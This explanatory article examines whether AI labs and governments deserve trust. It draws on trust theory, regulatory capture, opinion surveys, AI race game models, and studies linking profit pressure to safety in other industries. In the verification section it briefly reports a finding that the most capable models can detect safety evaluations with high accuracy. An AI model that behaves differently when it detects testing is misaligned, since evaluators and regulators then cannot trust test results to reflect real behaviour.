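# Trust in AI labs and governments: commercial incentives, competence and the technical capacity of regulators

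## What does it mean to trust an AI lab or a regulator?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models could do serious harm if they failed or someone misused them, and outsiders have few ways to examine them. Customers and governments therefore rely heavily on what the labs tell them, and citizens rely on governments to notice when a lab is careless or dishonest. Philosophers, management scholars and economists studied this kind of dependence long before AI companies existed, and the debate about AI borrows most of its concepts from their work.

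Suppose a lab has trained a model and wants to release it. The lab's published safety framework sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the framework, staff do pre-deployment testing, which means checking the model before release for dangerous abilities, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, such as refusals that a persistent user can get around. Most of the tests have turned up nothing alarming, but the slowest needs three more weeks and a competitor launches on Monday. The managers have to decide whether to wait. If they release the model and write to a government office that it falls below the framework's danger threshold, an official there has to decide whether to believe them.

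If a lab's managers cut a test short, the regulator knows only if they chose to write it down. This information asymmetry leaves the regulator dependent on what the company tells it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several AI governance arrangements, treats the labs' voluntary commitments as the worst case in its sample. Labs write the commitments, pick the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results. Several have delayed or restricted a model because of their own tests, but under a voluntary commitment nobody outside the lab can make them do so.

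### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that public debate usually starts with trust when it should start with trustworthiness, the set of qualities that make an institution deserve trust. Pollsters can measure trust by asking people about it, but evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to collect because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. People also misplace both trust and distrust. Professional investors gave Bernard Madoff billions, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. So opinion polls about AI companies can't help the official decide whether to trust the lab or the document on her desk.

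Behaviour can be a better guide to trust than polls. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people who mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so people who keep drinking it probably trust it more than they admit. This inference fails when people cannot opt out. Someone who has never used a chatbot is still exposed to a weapon that a stranger built with a chatbot's help, so her failure to protest is not evidence that she trusts the lab that made it.

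O'Neill advises asking a narrower question. People seldom need a verdict on a whole profession or type of institution. They need to know whether a particular claim or commitment is sound, so they look for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. The official has to decide whether this lab's statement about this model, rather than AI companies in general, is reliable enough to act on.

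### Grounds for trust

The most useful breakdown of those qualities comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This vulnerability distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a manager would punish any betrayal, because he then risks little. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees are unwilling to take the risk of bringing him any.

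Mayer and colleagues then reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three:

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A good analyst may be hopeless with customers. By the same reasoning, a lab that excels at training models may know little about judging biological risk.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would be consistent, but it would not have integrity in this sense unless the truster shared the principle.

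Each can vary independently of the others, and each is a matter of degree. In their example, a would-be mentor with good character may know too little to help, and a well-meaning one who misjudges office politics can damage the career of the person he is trying to help.

Mayer and colleagues built this model for one individual trusting another, and it fits less well when the trusted party is a corporation. Individual managers may care about the public, but managers leave, and boards replace them. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin offered an account of trust that doesn't require affection, which he called encapsulated interest. In his account, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. A lab that hopes for government contracts, or for lenient treatment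 in the next AI law, has that kind of reason to be honest with the official.

The account also shows when such trust fails. If the lab expects nobody to discover the unfinished test, skipping it puts no relationship at risk, so information asymmetry weakens the motive that Hardin describes. That motive also extends only to those the lab values dealing with, such as investors, large customers and perhaps ministers. The people whom a misused model would hurt may have no dealings with the lab at all. In Crooked Timber's *Trust and interests* (2007), an academic who studies trust makes the general point that without outside sanctions, powerful people mostly have little interest in behaving well towards weaker ones. Some do so anyway, out of decency, but he would not count on it.

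The same question applies to governments. An agency depends on the legislature that funds it and the voters who elect that legislature, and it deals every week with the industry it oversees. Its relationship with any of the three might be the one it most wants to keep. Hardin later defended the idea of government without trust. Möllering (2013) replied in *Comment on Hardin, ‘Government without trust’* that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far.

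### The incentives test and the competence test

Two tests come out of this, and they apply to labs and governments alike.

An institution meets the competence test, which is based on Mayer's concept of ability, if it can find out whether an action is safe and then carry out the safe course. For a regulator, this depends on technical capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access and money to check a company's claims itself.

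The incentives test is whether the institution has reason to choose the safe course even when doing so is otherwise against its interests. It replaces benevolence, which outsiders can hardly observe in a company, with things they can sometimes observe, such as who profits from a release, who can dismiss the managers, and what penalties a false statement would bring. Integrity is harder to fit into this test. Outsiders learn about it mainly in hindsight, from what an institution did when keeping its word was against its interests, and that record is evidence of how it will respond to its incentives next time. Treating integrity this way will underrate an institution that has poor incentives but is run by scrupulous people. Because those people can leave, this seems the better error to make when a technology's stakes are high.

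An institution can pass one test and fail the other.

| | Able to judge and act safely | Not able to |
|---|---|---|
| **Has reason to act safely** | The lab waits for the last test and reads it correctly. The regulator would notice if it had not. | The lab waits, but its test is too weak to reveal the danger. The regulator wants to protect the public and cannot see the flaw. |
| **Has reason not to** | The lab knows what the missing test might show and releases anyway. The regulator sees the gap and keeps quiet. | The lab rushes out a model it does not understand. The regulator neither can check nor wants to. |

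Three of these failures may look identical from outside, because in each a lab released a dangerous model and a government let it. Their remedies have little in common. If a lab's managers overrule their own safety researchers, hiring more researchers will do little, but penalties, legal liability or different owners might change the managers' minds. A lab that looked honestly and missed the danger needs better science. Penalties help much less there and may even lead the lab to look less hard, since a company cannot report what it never found. A regulator with good intentions but no engineers needs to hire some, which stricter conflict-of-interest rules will not achieve.

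Investors show how the tests interact. In principle, they could improve a lab's incentives by paying more for careful companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues that markets reward speed and user engagement over trustworthiness, cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in such practices, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small. If the pattern holds, though, many investors would like to reward careful labs but cannot identify them, and this lack of competence weakens labs' incentive to be careful.

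### Verification

The official might not need to trust the lab if its claims could be checked. O'Neill wrote that people who have proof do not need trust, and Mayer's example of the employee with the watchful manager illustrates a similar point about control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) builds on this idea by proposing that independent auditors get deep, secure access to a lab's non-public information, verify its safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders could use, so that nobody has to rely on companies "grading their own homework".

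Verification reduces how much trust an official needs and shifts the rest from the lab to whoever does the checking. O'Neill asked whether the usual guardians (auditors, examiners, police) were themselves trustworthy. She concluded that every elaborate safeguard finally rests on trust in someone, because all guarantees are incomplete. An auditor who depends on the lab for next year's fee can have incentives that make them untrustworthy, just as the lab can.

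An auditor can also fail on competence, and in AI that may be the more common failure. To check the lab's claim, the official's staff would have to know that the missing test exists and why it matters. They would need access to the model, and enough computing power and skill to run the test. If the model fails to help with a weapon, it may lack the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly, so the staff would have to be good at drawing out what it can do. They would also have to consider whether the model behaved normally during the test, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the most capable models can detect safety evaluations with high accuracy. An official whose staff can do none of this can still accept the report and declare the lab compliant.

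O'Neill described how doctors, who must obtain informed consent, hand patients forms that many of them cannot understand, and the patients sign. The signature protects the hospital from liability but does not show whether the patient understood the operation. She wanted any system of accountability to give institutions a reason to behave well and outsiders evidence they can use. A badly chosen measure can fail to do either. If officials judge schools by exam passes, the schools have reason to pick the easier exam board. Similarly, a lab that wins approval by passing tests it chose itself has reason to choose easy ones.

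### Dependence and capture

Even an honest regulator may depend on the industry for knowledge. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models this formally. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm, in a field so complex that the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so it depends on the firm's willingness to make those efforts.

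A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can seek subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or legally enforced price-fixing. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new entrants who would share it. In his account, voters put up with this because they cannot vote on every issue separately and must leave representatives wide discretion.

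As evidence, Stigler examined the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railway hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened railways less, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is respectable evidence that interests shape rules, but it falls well short of showing that industries generally control their regulators, and a retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

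In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people now diagnose capture far too easily. They think anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit any new trunk airline since 1938 as a plain example of an industry using the state to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the industry's intent hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

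Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. Stigler worried about firms obtaining rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement loosened. Either could happen in AI. Established labs might favour licences that newcomers cannot afford, or press for testing requirements too weak to delay anyone.

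The first of the three requirements is hard to meet in a young field. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. Where no statute yet sets out what an AI regulator is for, a critic has little basis for showing that it has drifted from its purpose. Dependence and capture can also overlap. If a regulator's staff learn the subject mainly from the labs, they may come to share the labs' assumptions about which risks are serious. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture, and they require the same proof of intent before using the term. The official who believed the lab's report may have been serving the industry, or she may have had nobody in the office who could tell that a test was missing. An investigator would need to know what her staff understood when the report arrived and what the lab had done to influence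 them.

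## Whom does the public trust with AI, and why?

Public opinion in the United States is mostly unfavourable to both companies and the government on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, run from 17 to 23 February 2026. In it, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", the same share as in 2024. Members of the public form these opinions knowing even less than government officials do about how labs test their models.

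These two figures don't show that Americans distrust their government more than AI companies, because the questions were worded differently. "Effectively", the word used for the government, is mostly about competence, while "responsibly", the word used for the companies, is mostly about intentions. Someone who thought both institutions were well-meaning but incompetent could express confidence in the companies and none in the government.

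*Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), by Fathom, allows a fairer comparison because it used the same wording for every institution. Fathom is an American organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. In 2,036 interviews between 28 August and 4 September 2025, it asked people how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

| Share who trust | "A lot" | "A lot" or "some" | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
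|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 22% | 56% | 56% | 59% | 48% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 20% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| Federal government agencies | 14% | 42% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

(The party columns combine "a lot" and "some".) Elected officials in Washington scored even lower, at 35%. Fathom presents the result as a mandate for oversight by independent experts, the policy it advocates, but the support is weaker than that suggests. The share of people who trust experts a lot is only two points higher than the share who trust technology companies a lot. The question also described the experts as including people "from groups representing the public interest". An auditor paid by the lab might have scored lower.

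Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found much lower trust in companies. In it, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Part of the gap with Fathom's 50% is probably because respondents had different companies in mind. A business using AI could be an employer that screens job applicants with a chatbot, and people may dislike that employer without having any view of OpenAI.

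None of these questions was about a specific lab, and few respondents could have judged one from experience. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, but only 6% had used Anthropic's Claude.

### The partisan reversal

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.) Similar shares of Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%) lacked confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%.

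The reversal was already visible in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In a separate Pew survey from that month, cited by The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Respondents had had little time to judge the new administration's approach to regulation, so much of the change probably reflects which party held the presidency. Later events may have hardened Democrats' views. The Next Web points to months of internal deliberation and a scrapped executive order that left the country without a coherent federal framework. Over the same period, Republicans remained more confident than they had been under Biden.

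### Other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%), while Great Britain was at 39%. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%).

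Survey wording and method also affect the results. When Pew asked in spring 2025 about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans trusted their government, much higher than 31%, and 47% did not. Pew asked similar questions about foreign powers in 25 countries, where a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government.

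British polling has focused more on what people want from regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute. It found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in the previous survey. In later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by TechRound, 89% wanted an independent regulator. The same polling found that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when shaping AI rules, which is a concern about its incentives rather than its competence.

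Britons are also wary of the state's use of AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports an Opinium poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

### What people hold against companies and governments

Fathom also ran four online focus groups with Ohio and California voters in August 2025. In the comments it published, voters doubted companies' incentives and the government's competence. An Ohio independent said of AI companies that "money is a huge driving force" and that they arrange things to avoid accountability. A California Democrat said that "our legislators aren't AI experts", and an Ohio independent complained that the federal government was very slow. Fathom chose which remarks to print, so they do not show how common each complaint is. British research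 offers some support for the doubts about companies. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025) describes worries about AI in Britain as closely tied to the power, profits and motives of technology companies.

People do not always trust governments' intentions more than their competence. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes a 2025 survey across its member countries in which people rated, from zero to ten, their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. A rating of six or more counted as confident. On average, 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs, but only 35% of fair treatment, 34% of transparency and 32% of protection of personal data. Protecting data takes skill as well as good intentions, so the outcomes don't divide neatly between the two. Still, people seem readier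 to believe that an agency can make AI work than that it will use AI fairly and openly. The voters in Fathom's groups were discussing a harder task, keeping up with the companies that build the technology.

Familiarity with AI does not reliably produce trust. The OECD found that people who knew more about AI were more hopeful about government use of it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over two years, but trust in businesses fell in the second year. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do and are also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

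### Experiments on motives and competence

Experiments can separate the causes of trust by describing the same institution as skilled to some people and unskilled to others, or as honest to some and dishonest to others. Surveys cannot, because people who think a company is greedy often think it is careless as well. There are few experiments of this kind on AI companies, if any. The closest match concerns capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, another technology that laypeople can hardly evaluate for themselves.

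*Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) describes two experiments. In the first, 73 students at Leiden University read about an unnamed "Organization A". Half read that it had quite a lot of knowledge and experience of carbon dioxide and that its information was often accurate. The rest read that its knowledge was limited and its information not always accurate. Within each half, some read that the organisation favoured carbon storage and others that it was opposed.

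On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.24 for the competent organisation and 3.52 for the incompetent one. This effect is very large, with the description accounting for 58% of the variation in trust that the rest of the design left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.58). The description also determined whether the organisation's opinion affected students' acceptance of carbon storage. Students who thought the organisation competent rated their acceptance at 4.71 if it was in favour and 3.28 if it was against. Students who thought it incompetent gave 4.25 and 4.60, a difference that could be due to chance. This interaction was also large (effect size 0.24), but with about 18 students in each group, the exact numbers deserve little weight.

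The second experiment varied the organisation's honesty, openness and concern for the public interest. Terwel predicted the reverse, that an organisation's position would matter most when people thought it lacked integrity, because they would tend to oppose whatever it recommended. The results were consistent with this. The prediction drew on earlier psychological research, which found that people gave more weight to good news than bad when judging someone's ability, but did the opposite when judging integrity. If the same holds for AI, a lab could recover more easily from a technical mistake than from a lie.

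Terwel cites work by Kim and colleagues on regaining lost trust. Apologies worked better than denials after a failure of competence, but denials worked better after a failure of integrity. If this holds for AI labs, a lab accused of hiding a test result would have a reason to deny it, whether or not the accusation was true.

People also have to judge motives they cannot see. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested a model in which people infer an adviser's competence from the quality of past advice and infer motives from how closely the adviser's values resemble their own. They found that the two separately influenced how well advice about risk worked. Shared values would help explain the partisan reversal in the United States. A Republican who knows nothing about the government's AI testing staff still knows which party is in power, and can take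 that as a sign of the government's intentions.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues on trust in government use of AI. General information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust, on how trustworthy they thought the government's projects were, or on their support for the policy. Their existing privacy worries and existing trust in government or AI were better predictors. The Leiden students may have responded differently because they had never heard of Organization A, so two sentences could form their whole opinion of it, whereas Belgians had years of experience with their government. A well-known lab is probably in a similar position to the Belgian government, and a new, unknown testing office is closer to Organization A.

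### Warranted distrust and misplaced trust

Low public trust in an institution is a mistake only if the institution deserves more. Evidence could support or refute the Ohio voter's view that money drives AI companies and the California voter's view that legislators lack expertise. If these voters are right, an advertising campaign that raised trust would leave people worse informed. Distrust of a company can be reasonable even without evidence of misconduct, if a mistake could do severe harm and nobody outside the company has checked its claims.

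High trust can be just as poorly founded. The Leiden students trusted an organisation more because an experimenter told them it was knowledgeable, which they couldn't check. Any lab can publish a similar short statement about itself. Singapore's 81% doesn't show that its regulators are good at overseeing AI either, though they may be. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries are also the most optimistic about AI in general, and some of the trust in their governments may be part of that optimism.

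People who doubt their government's ability to regulate AI often still want it to do so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026, dates that overlap with Pew's survey. 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said "too much". Pew and Annenberg questioned different people, but if 67% of Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, as Pew found, and 65% think it has regulated too little, then at least 32% (67 plus 65, minus 100) must hold both views.

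The 65% figure makes the demand look firmer than it is. A 50-state survey from 2025, reported by Stanford HAI, let respondents answer "not sure", and about a third did. Another 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough, and 27% expected it to go too far.

People who distrust the government are somewhat less likely to support AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. It found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These correlations cannot show that trust caused the preferences, but they suggest why people who distrust both institutions may not oppose regulation, since doubts about companies and fear of the technology may offset doubts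 about government. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which used an earlier American survey from June 2018, found that trust in particular institutions did not predict support for developing AI.

People can reasonably want rules from a government they consider inept. "Too little" may be a complaint about the ineptitude itself, and a demand that the government hire competent people. Suppose a weak regulator stops only one in five dangerous releases. Leaving aside the cost of the rules, the public is still safer than with no regulator, unless the regulator's presence leads companies to attempt over 25% more dangerous releases. That could happen if official approval made customers, journalists and the labs' own staff less watchful. Someone who thinks a regulator incompetent therefore has good reason both to want it to exist and to stay watchful when it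 declares a model safe.

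## Does commercial pressure make firms less safe?

An Ohio voter told Fathom that money drives AI companies. Economists have tested versions of that claim in airlines, factories, coal mines, nursing homes and nuclear power stations. In most of these industries, some form of commercial pressure (the influence of revenue, investors and rivals on a company's decisions) made firms less safe. Nuclear power is the main exception. American plants that moved into competitive markets seem, if anything, to have become safer.

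There is reason to expect commercial pressure to make firms less safe, because a firm spends its own money and time on safety work while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as a plant's neighbours or people who could be harmed by a misused AI model. Even a monopolist would therefore do less of this work than the public would want. Competition makes delay more expensive. A monopolist that held back its model for a final three-week test would lose three weeks of revenue, but a lab whose competitor launched in that time might lose customers for good. The competitor faces the same risk, so both labs have a reason to hurry, and more so when they see the other hurrying.

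### Two labs and one prize

An invented example shows how this can leave both labs worse off. Two labs compete for a market worth 100 to the winner, and each can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 1%. If only one is hasty, it has an 80% chance of winning and the risk is 5%. If both are hasty, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk is 10%. A disaster costs each lab 100, whichever lab caused it. A lab's expected payoff is therefore 100 times its chance of winning, minus 100 times the risk of disaster.

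| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 50 − 1 = 49 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| **Lab is hasty** | 80 − 5 = 75 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Each lab does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It gets 75 instead of 49 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 15 if the rival is hasty. But when both are hasty, each gets 40, which is less than the 49 each would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab has improved its chance of winning, and a disaster is ten times as likely. The payoffs also leave out harm to everyone else. If the public lost 10,000 in a disaster, its expected loss would rise from 100 to 1,000 without changing either lab's payoffs.

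The result depends on L, the amount a lab would itself lose in a disaster. Against a careful rival, haste adds 30 to a lab's expected winnings and four percentage points to the risk of disaster, so it is no longer worthwhile once 0.04 × L exceeds 30, or L exceeds 750. Against a hasty rival, haste adds the same 30 but five points of risk, which lowers the threshold to 600. Both labs are therefore careful if L is above 750 and hasty if it is below 600. In between, each lab does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one is hasty and the other is careful.

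*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the popular view that the race is one and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. Those estimates matter in the two-lab example because managers who expected a disaster to kill them too might well put L above 750, in which case they would not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Since both labs prefer 49 to 40, they could in principle agree to be careful. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and in the United States the agreement might be illegal. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that a court could see a coordinated pause in development as a restriction of output, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. He thinks the uncertainty may also deter labs from cooperation that courts would allow. The federal antitrust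 agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

### Races with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

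If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the rival's AI would also have succeeded with probability s. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n. This gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en.

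With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

In the model, giving teams more information about capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is the same if every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Labs that publish how capable their models are could therefore make a race more dangerous. But the model doesn't include a regulator, so it cannot show whether the benefit of officials learning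 from the same publications would outweigh this danger.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions always slow a team down and never help it win, and that a single race decides everything.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), considers how many firms should compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Its model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

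When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same happens in the two-lab example when L is 550. Two hasty labs each expect to lose 5 (50 − 55), but a lab that became careful on its own would expect to lose 7.5 (20 − 27.5).

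In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but above that number it increases the risk. A firm can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly itself. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that labs calling for regulation while investing billions may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because such rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Stigler would have suspected these labs of wanting to keep out newcomers. Either motive could lead a lab to call for regulation, so the call alone is poor evidence for either.

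### What makes safety pay

The race models leave out most of the forces that reward a firm for being safe. Liability is the most direct, since a firm that must compensate its victims has reason to treat their losses as its own. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If losing 300 would bankrupt a lab in the two-lab example, a court award of 10,000 would deter it no more than an award of 300, well short of the 750 that makes both labs careful.

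The law sometimes limits how much a firm must pay for an accident. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, describes how the Price-Anderson Act does this for American nuclear operators. As of 2010, they had to buy $375 million of private insurance and, after an accident, pay about $112 million per reactor into a joint pool. The federal government was responsible for any damages beyond those amounts.

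Firms can also lose money if they get a reputation for carelessness. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of American airlines, Rose (1990) noted that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to monitor an airline's safety and to penalise one that spends too little on it. Passengers can insist on lower fares, employees can demand higher wages and insurers can charge higher premiums. But these penalties may not produce the right level of spending if the airline knows more about its own safety than they do. Frontier labs have a similar advantage over their customers, most of whom could not tell a thorough safety test from a weak one.

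In some cases the same work makes a product both safer and more profitable. Maintenance that stops a reactor from shutting down unexpectedly may also prevent an accident. Customers will pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files by mistake, and the research that makes it dependable may also make it easier to control. But few customers will pay extra for a test of whether the model would help a stranger build a biological weapon.

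### Firms short of money or close to a target

Rose found that airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. She compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating profit margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not itself explain the low profit. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in safety across the industry. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

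This estimate was on the edge of statistical significance. The effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, which makes it unlikely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect among the largest. She suggested that the largest airlines might find it easier to raise money or that the Federal Aviation Administration might watch them more closely.

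Rose's results give more reason to worry about thin profits than about competition. Airlines faced much more price competition after the government ended economic regulation of the industry in 1978, but she found no increase in accident risk.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which results departed from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. An airline having a terrible year might therefore be safer than one just short of its profit goal.

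Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern among American companies under pressure to meet stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. A company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast by even a cent. Injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat their forecasts than at other firms. In data for 2002 to 2011, that was roughly one worker injured in 24 instead of one in 27, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because the safer firms included those that missed their forecasts. Managers who are slightly short of a target can reach it by spending less on training and supervision or by making people work faster and longer, and both were associated with more injuries at these firms.

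In their summary of the research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel also report that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, since unions negotiate for safety measures and enforce them. It was also weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Attention from investors may even protect workers in some circumstances. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and finds that managers of these firms are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

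Debt is another source of pressure, because interest payments use cash that could have paid for new equipment or training. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the firms that owned them. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms vary), injury rates at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a full day was 6.5% higher.

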